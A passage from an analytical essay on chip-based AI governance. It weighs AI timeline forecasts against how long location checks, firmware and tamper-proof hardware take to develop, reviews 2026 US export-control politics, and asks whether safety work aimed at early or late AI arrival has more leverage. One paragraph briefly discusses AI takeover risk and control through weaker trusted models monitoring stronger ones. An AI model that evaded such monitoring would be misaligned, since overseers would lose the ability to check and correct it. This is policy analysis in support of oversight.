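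For chip governance, 40% is probably too much weight to give the period after 2036, because decisions about how to expand civilisation may have little to do with who can carry out a large training run. The split is also a rough set of numbers that one person endorsed in conversation. The most useful figure for a chip mechanism probably lies somewhere between Greenblatt's capability forecast and his decision-importance distribution.

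### The chance of being in time

The next table gives the share of each distribution that falls after the start of 2029, 2033 and 2037. Some forecasters stated only one or two points on their distributions, so some entries are ranges or limits. Greenblatt's range for 2033 assumes that the yearly probability is no higher after March 2031 than before.

| Forecast | What it covers | Left after start of 2029 | After start of 2033 | After start of 2037 |
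|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | over 40% | 20–40% | under 20% |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | about 70% | about 30–50% | under 50% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Top-expert-level AI | 72% | 37% | 24% |
| Ord | Transformative AI | about 90% | about 70% | about 55% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, strictly defined | over 60% | over 60% | over 60% |
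| Greenblatt, via Levin | Decision importance | 85% | 60% | 40% |

A mechanism ready in 2029 has a reasonable chance of being in time under every forecast in the table. For one ready in 2037, the chance is under 20% by Halstead's forecast and over 60% by the expert panel's. The case for firmware and quick retrofits therefore depends much less on a person's timelines than the case for tamper-proof chips does.

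The newest forecasts from Lifland and colleagues would lower the values in the top rows a lot. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, even a mechanism ready in January 2028 has less than a 50% chance of coming first. On that view, only location checks and perhaps some firmware could be ready in time.

However, this forecast and Halstead's both assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast how AI would develop if it progressed as fast as is technically feasible, because it considers this more informative than guessing how likely a slowdown is. An estimate of the value of chip governance needs to include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the event has a 60% chance of happening before 2029 without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past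 that date. The chance before 2029 falls to 45% (three quarters of 60%), and the chance that a mechanism ready in January 2029 is in time rises from 40% to 55%. The mechanism would also be most useful to governments that had agreed to a slowdown, because they would need a way to check it.

### How far the answer depends on the event

Among forecasters who expect a fast sequence of events, it hardly matters which event they pick. In an AI Futures Project comparison of his forecast with Kokotajlo's, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo's settings gave about one year between Automated Coder and superintelligence. The most important setting was how quickly AI improves at research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Replacing only that setting with Lifland's more cautious value lengthened the gap to 1.75 years, still shorter than almost any estimate of the lag for a new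 chip.

Shifting the forecast event by a year or two matters most in the years where a forecast puts the most probability. Kokotajlo's curve puts 35% in the four years from 2029, or about 9 percentage points a year. If the event that matters for chip governance comes two years after the one he forecasts, a mechanism ready in January 2029 would also gain some probability from 2027 and 2028, when his curve is near its peak. Its chance of being in time would then rise well above 72%. After 2033 his curve puts only about 3 points in each year, so the same shift would raise the chance much less for a tamper-proof chip due in 2037.

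The choice of event matters far more in surveys. Wesney notes that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 50% date was 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view for the questions to measure. Such surveys are therefore weak support for a precise chance of arrival after 2037, although they show that many researchers were not confident of early arrival.

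Automated Coder is probably too early a deadline for chip governance. Governments could still inspect data centres and negotiate limits after a company no longer needs human programmers, though they may have less time to do so. Top-expert-level AI is a better choice, and transformative AI as Ord defines it is better still, because he expects significant disruption to plans after that point. People who cite an Automated Coder date to argue that a mechanism would come too late should add the time they expect between that event and the real deadline.

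### A broad distribution or a sharper one

Ord argues that nearly everyone should have a broad probability distribution over when AI will arrive. Well-informed people still disagree about the date, and a narrow range would mean giving very little chance that any of one's peers has a better estimate. These people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge. Many are very uncertain themselves, and the individual forecasts by experts and commentators that Ord reviews typically have 80% intervals decades wide. He thinks it would be reasonable to average three forecasts made in 2023 by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, whose medians were very different but whose curves overlapped a lot.

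The argument against Ord is that the evidence has improved enough to support a more precise forecast. Greenblatt agrees with much of Ord's essay and accepts that there is no consensus, but he thinks the arguments for short timelines are good and does not lengthen his own timelines much to account for other experts' views.

Better measures are the main reason to think a sharper forecast is possible. Earlier versions of the AI Futures Project's model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises that approach because a single setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, could move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That sensitivity seems to favour a broad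 forecast, but METR's note also suggests that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, could give much tighter estimates.

By August, the AI Futures Project had made coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, its favourite method. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* now, has to reach *U*<sub>AC</sub> for Automated Coder, and the quantity doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

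*D* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These imply a wait of 5 × log<sub>2</sub>19, or about 21 months, until roughly May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as something like a lower bound, the wait would be about 44 months and the date would be spring 2030. Even a huge error about current uplift moves the date by only about two years. A doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 would have about the same effect, pushing the date to early 2030.

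The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates for Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he guessed the settings for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Some of the uplift figures also come from surveys of Anthropic staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

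Evidence from real work is mixed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks and forecasts imply. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the time horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's tasks, perhaps by a factor of two or three, and that gap does not seem to be growing quickly. So how close AI is to automating research depends on how much research resembles the easily checked tasks, which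 nobody has measured well.

The disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo is good evidence for Ord's view. They work in the same group, use the same model and see the same data, but by August their forecasts had not converged. Different settings in the model explain part of the gap between their forecasts for Automated Coder. Lifland guessed that the biggest remaining difference was in their intuitions about where progress in coding agents is heading. He found it somewhat concerning that the gap between their dates had not narrowed.

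The evidence justifies more probability on the next two or three years than Ord gave them, at least for the automation of AI research. It bears much less on the late part of the distribution, which matters most for slow mechanisms. A trend that reaches some threshold in 2028 does not show when AI would get there if the trend broke, so the probability left for the 2030s depends mostly on how likely a person thinks it is that the model is wrong. Halstead, for example, cut the model's probability of Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% to allow for factors the model leaves out. This nearly doubled the probability of a later date, from just over 10% to 20%.

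The same reasoning applies to someone who gives weight *w* to a sharp forecast, in which transformative AI certainly arrives before 2033, and the remaining weight to Ord's forecast, which puts about 70% of the probability in 2033 or later. A mechanism ready in 2033 then has a 0.7 × (1 − *w*) chance of being in time. An even split gives 35%, and 80% confidence in the sharp forecast still gives 14%. Getting the chance below 5% takes about 93% confidence, and Ord's argument from expert disagreement is most convincing against confidence that high.

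## How policy and control of the chip supply change with time

A finished mechanism has no effect until a government requires it or a chipmaker chooses to include it. Policy tractability, meaning how likely governments are to adopt and enforce a chip rule in a given period, therefore matters as well as readiness. Tractability may rise with time because governments are slow, but time also lets other countries build their own chip industries, and a US rule has little effect on a chip that China designs and makes itself.

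Siméon Campos and Amber Ace discussed both effects in 2022, comparing AGI arriving before and after 2030. If it arrived before 2030, they gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effects, because advocates would need years to shift public opinion and politicians would wait for voters to care. They gave a 60% chance that the supply of computing power would still be centralised at that point. If AGI arrived after 2030, they thought it 90% likely that there would be more chip suppliers, counting only those with over 1% of their market. These estimates suggest that in the early period a few companies could carry out a rule, but governments probably wouldn't impose one. Later governments might be willing to, but would have more companies to control.

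These percentages are personal judgements. Campos and Ace used "strong" to mean measures as drastic as requiring AI companies to cut their best models off from outside networks during training, so governments could adopt many chip rules before 2030 without contradicting these estimates.

Campos and Ace also suggested using the centralised supply chain to get safety mechanisms onto chips. A commenter replied that developing the mechanisms, convincing governments and replacing enough chips would mostly take too long for AGI before 2030, and that the plan relied on governments, which Campos and Ace had just described as unlikely to act in time. Campos agreed about anything that needs substantial hardware changes. But he said that monitoring large training runs doesn't require on-chip mechanisms, and that international coordination depends on persuading a couple of people in each government,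 which he saw as very different from changing national policy.

Campos's case for chip governance before 2030 relies mainly on doing without new hardware. His point about a few key people is harder to judge, because a handful of officials can settle a country's negotiating position, but a lasting rule about what chipmakers must build usually needs legislation and an agency with the staff to enforce it.

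In 2022, Campos and Ace guessed that a large enough shift in American opinion would take more than seven years, which now looks too long. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in the midterm elections. Those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs, so the poll is weak evidence of support for chip rules in particular. It does show that politicians no longer have to wait for voters to notice AI.

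### More time to legislate, more time to build rival chips

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members attach other measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. Each year before AI arrives is another chance to pass a chip rule this way. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a provision requiring chip companies to serve American buyers first, which Nvidia had opposed, was dropped from the fiscal 2026 bill. A year later, lawmakers were trying to attach language from four chip bills to the next defence bill. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that amending the EU's AI Act to require HEMs would take six months to three years, although an emergency could cut this to weeks.

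Governments also have more time to change policy when timelines are longer. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company. The administration has also moved to rescind an earlier rule that would have extended export restrictions to countries around the world. A mechanism that takes eight years to spread will see at least one change of president, and it is useful only if the government by then still wants to enforce the rule it supports.

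The chip supply is likely to become less concentrated over the same years, but how much this matters depends on where the new suppliers are. An American start-up that takes 5% of the market gives regulators one more company to deal with, but it is still subject to American law and probably still relies on TSMC to make its chips. A Chinese company that designs and makes its own chips is a much bigger problem, because the United States and its allies can no longer make it include governance mechanisms. Campos and Ace's 90% forecast covers both cases, so it is less informative about control of the supply than it first appears.

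China's own chip industry is growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the chip bills. This is a count of chips rather than computing power, so it doesn't give Huawei's share of the world's total. The Standard reports that Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres has fallen to almost nothing. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls Huawei's protected home market the strongest argument against tighter controls, because it gives the company the sales to build scale and improve its chips. Supporters of the controls reply that they have slowed China's progress on AI chips. The controls could hold China back for some years and still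 leave it less dependent on foreign chips afterwards.

Congress could keep the chip supply concentrated for longer. The proposed MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of important chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet lithography machines and advanced etching tools. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar limits before the United States acted alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill doesn't mention governance mechanisms, but if it worked, it would help one that is slow to put in place, because more of the world's chips would still come from countries able to require it.

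A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two trends combine. Suppose that from the start of 2027 governments have a 10% chance each year of adopting a chip rule if they haven't already. Suppose also that the share of new AI computing power they can control starts at 100% and shrinks by 10% each year. After *t* years, the chance that a rule exists is 1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup> and the controllable share is 0.9<sup>t</sup>. The expected share that a rule covers is the product:

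0.9<sup>t</sup> × (1 − 0.9<sup>t</sup>).

This peaks when 0.9<sup>t</sup> equals one half, after about 6.6 years. The next table keeps the yearly chance of adoption at 10% and varies how fast control shrinks.

| Yearly fall in the controllable share (invented) | Expected coverage peaks in | Expected coverage at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2037 | 39% |
| 10% | 2033 | 25% |
| 20% | 2030 | 14% |

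In this model, chip policy becomes more promising for a while and then less so, and the turning point depends on how quickly rival supply grows. The model leaves out the time needed to develop the mechanism. If control shrinks by 10% a year, the cooperating governments control only about 35% of new computing power by the start of 2037, roughly when a fully tamper-proof chip might be ready. Forecasting AI Futures also raises the worry that China's chip industry could catch up before engineers finish developing HEMs. If chip supply stays concentrated only about as long as development takes, the most secure mechanisms would be ready just as the cooperating governments lose the power to impose them.

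A shrinking American share of the chip supply hurts some uses of chip governance much more than others. Export controls work by denying chips to buyers who can't get good ones elsewhere, so a strong Chinese industry would defeat much of their purpose. A treaty between the United States and China depends less on American control of the supply, because China would have to agree to it anyway. With a larger Chinese industry, though, China would also have to put mechanisms in its own chips, and American inspectors would have to trust chips from Chinese factories. Domestic regulation would suffer least, as long as companies in the regulating country kept using chips from suppliers it controlled.

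### How fast policy moved in 2026

In late October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its members. Huang has said he never believed she was a spy. On 1 December, he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China.

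In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from getting around export controls by renting chips in overseas data centres. Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia's location requirement for newer overseas cloud companies followed on 30 November. Nvidia also said it had confidence in Congress to limit which chips it could export and in what quantities, a change from its long resistance to tighter controls.

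Work on both measures began well before the scandal. Nvidia warned in July that the Commerce proposal could have a material impact on its business, so officials had been working on it for months by the time the scandal broke. Nvidia announced its location tool in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The scandal may have determined when the measures took effect, but they took longer than a month to develop. A similar scandal could not have put a FlexHEG into service, because nobody had one to deploy.

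The events of 2026 suggest that political pressure can quickly bring in measures that people have already prepared. This weakens the claim that policy always takes many years, but it strengthens the case for developing mechanisms before governments want them. Advocates can't plan for a scandal in a particular year, though there are more years in which one could happen if advanced AI arrives later.

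Legislation moved more slowly. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and it still wasn't law at the start of December 2026, though it had strong support by then. Lawmakers were circulating revised language for the defence bill, and the House leaders of both parties had backed adding chip restrictions, as Lau and colleagues report. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next Congress will probably be at least as interested. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, and *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, who will take over from Scott, called for export control bills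 to become law.

Voluntary agreements came more easily because they require less. In September, six companies including Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is not legally enforceable. The accord covers how companies govern themselves and gives regulators no way to check what a chip computes. The same month, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios. Regular talks could help the two governments work out what a treaty should cover, but the governments are far from agreeing to put verification hardware in each other's data centres.

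### What the Chip Security Act would require

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), by Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, quotes the bill at length. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so the bill does not settle whether companies must track their chips. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement.

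Commerce could satisfy the act with audits and no location signals. The audits might also miss smuggled chips because, as Rehman points out, "periodic" doesn't mean random, and a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. According to ZDNet Korea, the commerce secretary could also, after consulting other departments, waive some rules if they would harm American competitiveness.

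The act's wording is particularly unhelpful for mechanisms that take longer to develop, because the text Rehman quotes calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the act becomes law. If the act passed in December 2026, it would favour methods available now, such as location pings and audits, and wouldn't oblige anyone to adopt a tamper-proof enclosure that became feasible in 2033. The act also directs Commerce to study further safeguards, which could lead to stronger requirements, but Congress would probably have to pass another law to impose them.

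The industry has reportedly made different claims about feasibility in public and in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from an MIT Technology Review interview. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on Foster's word. It is plausible because Nvidia was already offering a tool that could show which country a chip was in.

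Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a verified licence before they could connect, similar to the offline licensing described earlier. If the bill passed and firmware could enforce it, chip rules could go beyond tracking before 2030 without a new generation of chips.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a milder measure than the Chip Security Act, has already advanced further. The Senate has passed it, and it would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines from successful cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It needs no new technology and would help investigators find large diversions, because several people usually know about them. It would do little to verify a treaty or limit a training run.

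### Checking the forecasts against events

In early 2026, Forecasting AI Futures estimated a roughly 50% chance that the United States would enact a location-verification requirement for exported chips before 2028, even if enforcement began later. At the time, the Chip Security Act was at an early stage, and few bills become law. Events since then should raise the estimate. The administration's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks, and by December the Chip Security Act had support from both parties and was part of the negotiations over another bill that Congress nearly always passes.

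Obstacles remain, however. The White House's AI adviser opposed a related licensing bill in January, and Congress dropped a chip provision from the previous year's defence bill. But Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Darrell West, of the Brookings Institution, expects Trump to sign almost anything in this year's defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Those measures might not include the Chip Security Act.

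The definition of a location requirement may matter as much as whether the act passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the act has a 50% chance of passing in the current defence bill and, if that fails, a 40% chance during 2027. Its chance of becoming law before 2028 would then be 70%. If there is only a 60% chance that Commerce would choose location checks over audits, the chance of a real location requirement falls to 42%. The news from November 2026 supports a substantial increase in the chance that the act becomes law, but a much smaller increase in the chance of a real location requirement.

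The forecast for a treaty is much lower. Forecasting AI Futures gives about a 15% chance that the United States and China will sign an AI development treaty involving HEMs by 2030, even a non-binding one. It starts from a 19% Metaculus forecast for any such treaty and assumes that nearly all of them would include HEMs. That assumption seems too generous, because a non-binding agreement could easily consist of shared principles and a hotline. The September dialogue looks more like a step towards that kind of agreement than towards verification hardware. If only half of possible treaties included HEMs, which is a guess, the chance would be about 10%.

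The post raises its estimate to about 30% if tamper-evident HEMs are available by 2029. If this refers to the same kind of treaty as the 15%, the two figures put a limit on the chance that the hardware will be ready. Let *p* be that chance and *q* the chance of a treaty if the hardware isn't ready. Then

0.15 = 0.30*p* + *q*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 30%, *q* is about 9%, and if *p* is 50%, *q* is zero. The post gives a 50% chance that such hardware will be on sale before 2030, which would make a treaty without it almost impossible. But the post also says governments could sign a treaty first and cooperate on the hardware afterwards, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong. The figures fit better if the 30% covers any AI treaty, since starting from 19%, a *p* of 50% gives a *q* of 8%.

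Even if the 30% estimate is correct, building the hardware would probably raise the chance of a treaty by less than the difference between 15% and 30%. Governments that are serious about a treaty are more likely to pay for the hardware, so the two would tend to occur together even if the hardware didn't cause the treaty. The effect could still be very valuable, because a treaty that both sides can verify is worth more than one that neither can.

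The post also gives about a 25% chance that the EU will require some form of HEM before 2029, and about a 35% chance that allied countries will coordinate on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware by 2030. In 2026, Washington pressed its allies mostly to withhold chipmaking equipment from China. This shows that it is willing to push them hard on chips, but the pressure could also use up goodwill that a joint hardware standard would need. The post acknowledges that all its probabilities feel somewhat high given the development times, but predicts that AI incidents will become more frequent and severe, which would make governments act faster.

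International tension makes a US location requirement more likely, because Washington has more reason to keep chips out of China, but it makes a treaty less likely. The Business Times expects Beijing to see the new chip bills as escalation. If China comes to see location checks as a tool for denying it chips, it may be less willing to accept similar hardware as a neutral way to verify a treaty. Early success with export controls could then make more ambitious uses of chip governance harder.

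### Harms, and whether time makes them worse

Chip rules could speed the growth of rival industries, which would make the rules less effective. A former congressman writing in Townhall voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a supply chain without American parts and advertising their satellites as free of the rules. He expects the same from chip buyers who don't want American tracking. The comparison probably overstates how quickly buyers could leave, since advanced chips are very hard to make and few companies can do it. But foreign buyers don't need the best chips for every use, and those who build on a rival's chips and software may not return to American ones.

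This harm begins well before the benefits. A rule gives buyers a reason to look for other suppliers as soon as governments announce it, but it constrains training only after enough chips carry the mechanism. Rivals will have had little time to respond if transformative AI arrives in 2029, and by 2045 China will probably have built a strong chip industry with or without the rule. The harm is therefore likely to be largest if transformative AI arrives between those dates, when a few years' difference in the growth of rival suppliers could matter most.

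The rules also burden honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance, and he worried about vilifying an entire region. Good location checks could reduce this burden, because officials could approve honest buyers faster if they could verify where the chips were. Rudometkin's company is willing to install Nvidia's tool for that reason.

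Mechanisms that can limit what a chip does carry a greater risk of state abuse. Whoever issues licences could refuse them to political opponents, foreign competitors or companies that publish unwelcome research. Shepardson and colleagues report that Trump said in November that he had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang and that he doubted it would have done so otherwise. A president with that much influence over a chipmaker could also try to influence which customers it cuts off. His administration had earlier cleared H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue, which suggests that officials might bargain over licences.

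The risk of abuse grows with the number of chips covered and the number of years the system runs, because more governments will control it. More time to build the system also allows better safeguards. Legislators can require courts to approve license refusals, engineers can publish the design for outsiders to check, and treaty partners can divide the signing keys so that no single government controls them. Governments that build a licensing system in a hurry after an AI disaster are likely to skip some of these steps. So abuse is probably most likely if the mechanisms spread quickly in an emergency and then stay in use for decades.

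Weak mechanisms also carry the risk that people will rely on them too much. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for cloud companies that fail to install its tool, according to TechRadar. The tool also can't show who is using a chip remotely, so a chip could stay in an approved country while a Chinese company trained models on it. If Congress believed such a tool had solved smuggling, it might be slower to fund anything stronger. Over time, smugglers would learn to get around the checks, but each case that came to light would give legislators a reason to strengthen them.

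## Whether work aimed at early arrival is worth more

An hour of work may achieve more if AI arrives early than if it arrives late. People in AI safety use "leverage" for how much a unit of effort achieves if AI arrives in a given period, which is separate from how likely that period is. A chip that can't be ready before 2033 gets all its value from later periods, so it is worth much less if leverage is low in them. A person could therefore accept every date and probability so far and still doubt that a slow mechanism is worth building.

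People who debate leverage mostly have general safety work in mind, such as technical research, policy and recruitment. They often talk about early and late "worlds", meaning futures in which AI arrives early or late.

### Why early worlds might count for more

Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because they are more neglected. If AI transforms the world in 2028, the people working on its risks today are a large share of everyone who will have worked on them by then. If it happens in 2040, governments and many more researchers will probably have joined them. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the world isn't taking the prospect of very rapid AI progress in the next few years seriously, so the people who are have outsized influence.

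A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), put the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year. Suppose that all effort on AI risk grows at a rate *g* in that range, and that each doubling of the total work done is equally valuable. Both assumptions are simplifications. An extra hour of work is then worth

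(1 + *g*)<sup>n</sup>

times as much if AI arrives *n* years sooner. It is worth between 2.1 and 6.0 times as much if AI arrives in 2027 rather than 2035, and between 5.6 and 56 times as much if it arrives in 2027 rather than 2045.

The figures for 2045 are probably too high, because attention to AI may not keep growing. *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, an older forum discussion, includes a suggestion that worlds where advanced AI arrives very late would also be neglected, because AI would probably have gone through a slump by then and people might have dismissed those who warned about it as doomsayers.

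Growth also helps anyone who can save. In this simple model, if a donor's money grows as fast as everyone else's effort, the donor's share of the total is the same whenever AI arrives. Neglectedness therefore favours work aimed at early arrival mainly for resources that people can't store, such as a researcher's working hours this year.

Early worlds are also easier to predict. If AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies and countries will build it, roughly what techniques they will use, and which politicians will be in charge. Greenblatt thinks people reason better about events that feel close and concrete. Ord (2014) made a similar point twelve years earlier in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calling the problem nearsightedness. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value of the same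 research done later, since it could easily address the wrong risk. At the time, the median expert in a survey he cited gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, so he recommended building up people, money and influence first. The same argument now favours direct work for anyone who expects AI within a few years.

Early arrival is probably more dangerous too. Taylor and MacAskill expect AI to improve more abruptly if it arrives early. They think the most viable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to monitor and constrain stronger ones, which works less well when each model is far more capable than the last. But they also think early arrival could be safer in one respect, because an AI that arrives soon is especially likely to come from today's methods. Today's models learn from human text, which may make it relatively easy to train them to act on human values.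 Overall, they think the risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

The argument most relevant to slow projects comes from Delaney, who thinks it is easier to switch from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones than the reverse, because there is still time to make a new plan if AI doesn't arrive early. Greenblatt similarly expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late. Delaney makes an exception for plans such as community building, which take years of continuous effort and can't be rushed at the end. A new generation of chips is also an exception.

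### Why late worlds might count for more

People who care about AI risk will probably have more resources if AI arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill cite an estimate that the number of people in effective altruism grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Committed money grew by about 24% a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding funds from FTX, a crypto exchange that later collapsed. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and, as Delaney notes, will be more senior and influential in ten years.

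But growth doesn't justify holding back spending. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled the best spending schedule in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that the community was then spending at most 3% a year.

More time also brings better understanding. Arrival in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027 would give fields such as computer security and institutional design eight to eighteen more years to progress, perhaps with help from AI. Researchers have only recently begun to analyse some of the dangers in depth, including the use of AI to stage a coup. But the safety community will probably have less influence over AI projects later. Many of its members now work at or with the leading companies, and they would have much less access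 to a project run by a government, especially China's.

Some work has to happen in sequence. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where workers can't start on a storey until the one below it is finished. Adding people doesn't remove the wait, so such work may succeed only if AI arrives late. Ord is less certain of this effect than of the others he discusses, because examples from business suggest that projects need a head start of only a couple of years. Chip hardware is a stronger example than most research, because the waits come from factories and from data centres replacing their equipment, as well as from the engineers' own work.

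### How the risk of catastrophe changes the answer

People who disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can draw opposite conclusions about which arrival times to focus on. In the reasoning Delaney calls firefighting, someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely overall expects that much of the remaining risk probably comes from unusually early arrival, when the world is least prepared, so they should focus on early arrival if they want to prevent catastrophe.

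The idea of "playing to your outs", from the card game Magic: The Gathering, leads to the opposite conclusion. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely draws could still win and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish proposed this attitude in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* for people who think humanity will probably not survive advanced AI. Delaney applies it to timelines. If someone thinks catastrophe is very likely, most of the worlds in which humanity survives may be ones where AI came late, so work aimed at those worlds might be worth more.

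Both conclusions follow from the logistic success curve, which assumes that each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of success. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is *p*, a small effort that adds *e* to the log odds raises the chance by about

*e* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This is largest when *p* is 50% and close to zero when success or failure is almost certain. The next table uses invented numbers and sets *e* to 0.1.

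| Person | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI is early | Gain from the effort | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if AI is late | Gain from the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks catastrophe is unlikely | 70% | 2.1 points | 98% | 0.2 points |
| Thinks catastrophe is very likely | 1% | 0.1 points | 20% | 1.6 points |

On the optimist's assumptions, the effort does about ten times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late, while on the pessimist's it does about sixteen times as much good if AI arrives late. Someone with intermediate views could see the largest gain in either case. A riskier scenario is therefore not necessarily more worth working on, and Greenblatt acknowledges that this part of his argument is sensitive to his views on risk. *Success without dignity* takes the intermediate view that AI could go in many different directions and that extra effort is most valuable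 in such situations.

Pessimists can also try to delay AI instead of hoping it arrives late. Ladish's examples of looking for outs include governance strategies that could give people more time. He also warns against relying on a comfortable but improbable hope, and a person has to find a real out before playing to it. A slowdown that governments could verify might be a real out, because it would make AI arrive later, but only if the means of verification were ready in time.

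### Counting the value of the future

Taylor and MacAskill's main objection to favouring early worlds is that the usual arguments leave out half the calculation. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one, and how good it is may depend on when AI arrives. Let *p* be the chance of avoiding takeover and *v* the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 0 is the value after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If some work raises these to *p*′ and *v*′, the gain is

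*p*′*v*′ − *pv* = (*p*′ − *p*)*v* + *p*′(*v*′ − *v*).

They call the first part of the right-hand side "takeover impact" and the second part "trajectory impact". Safety researchers usually discuss only how large *p*′ − *p* could be in each period, but takeover impact also depends on *v*.

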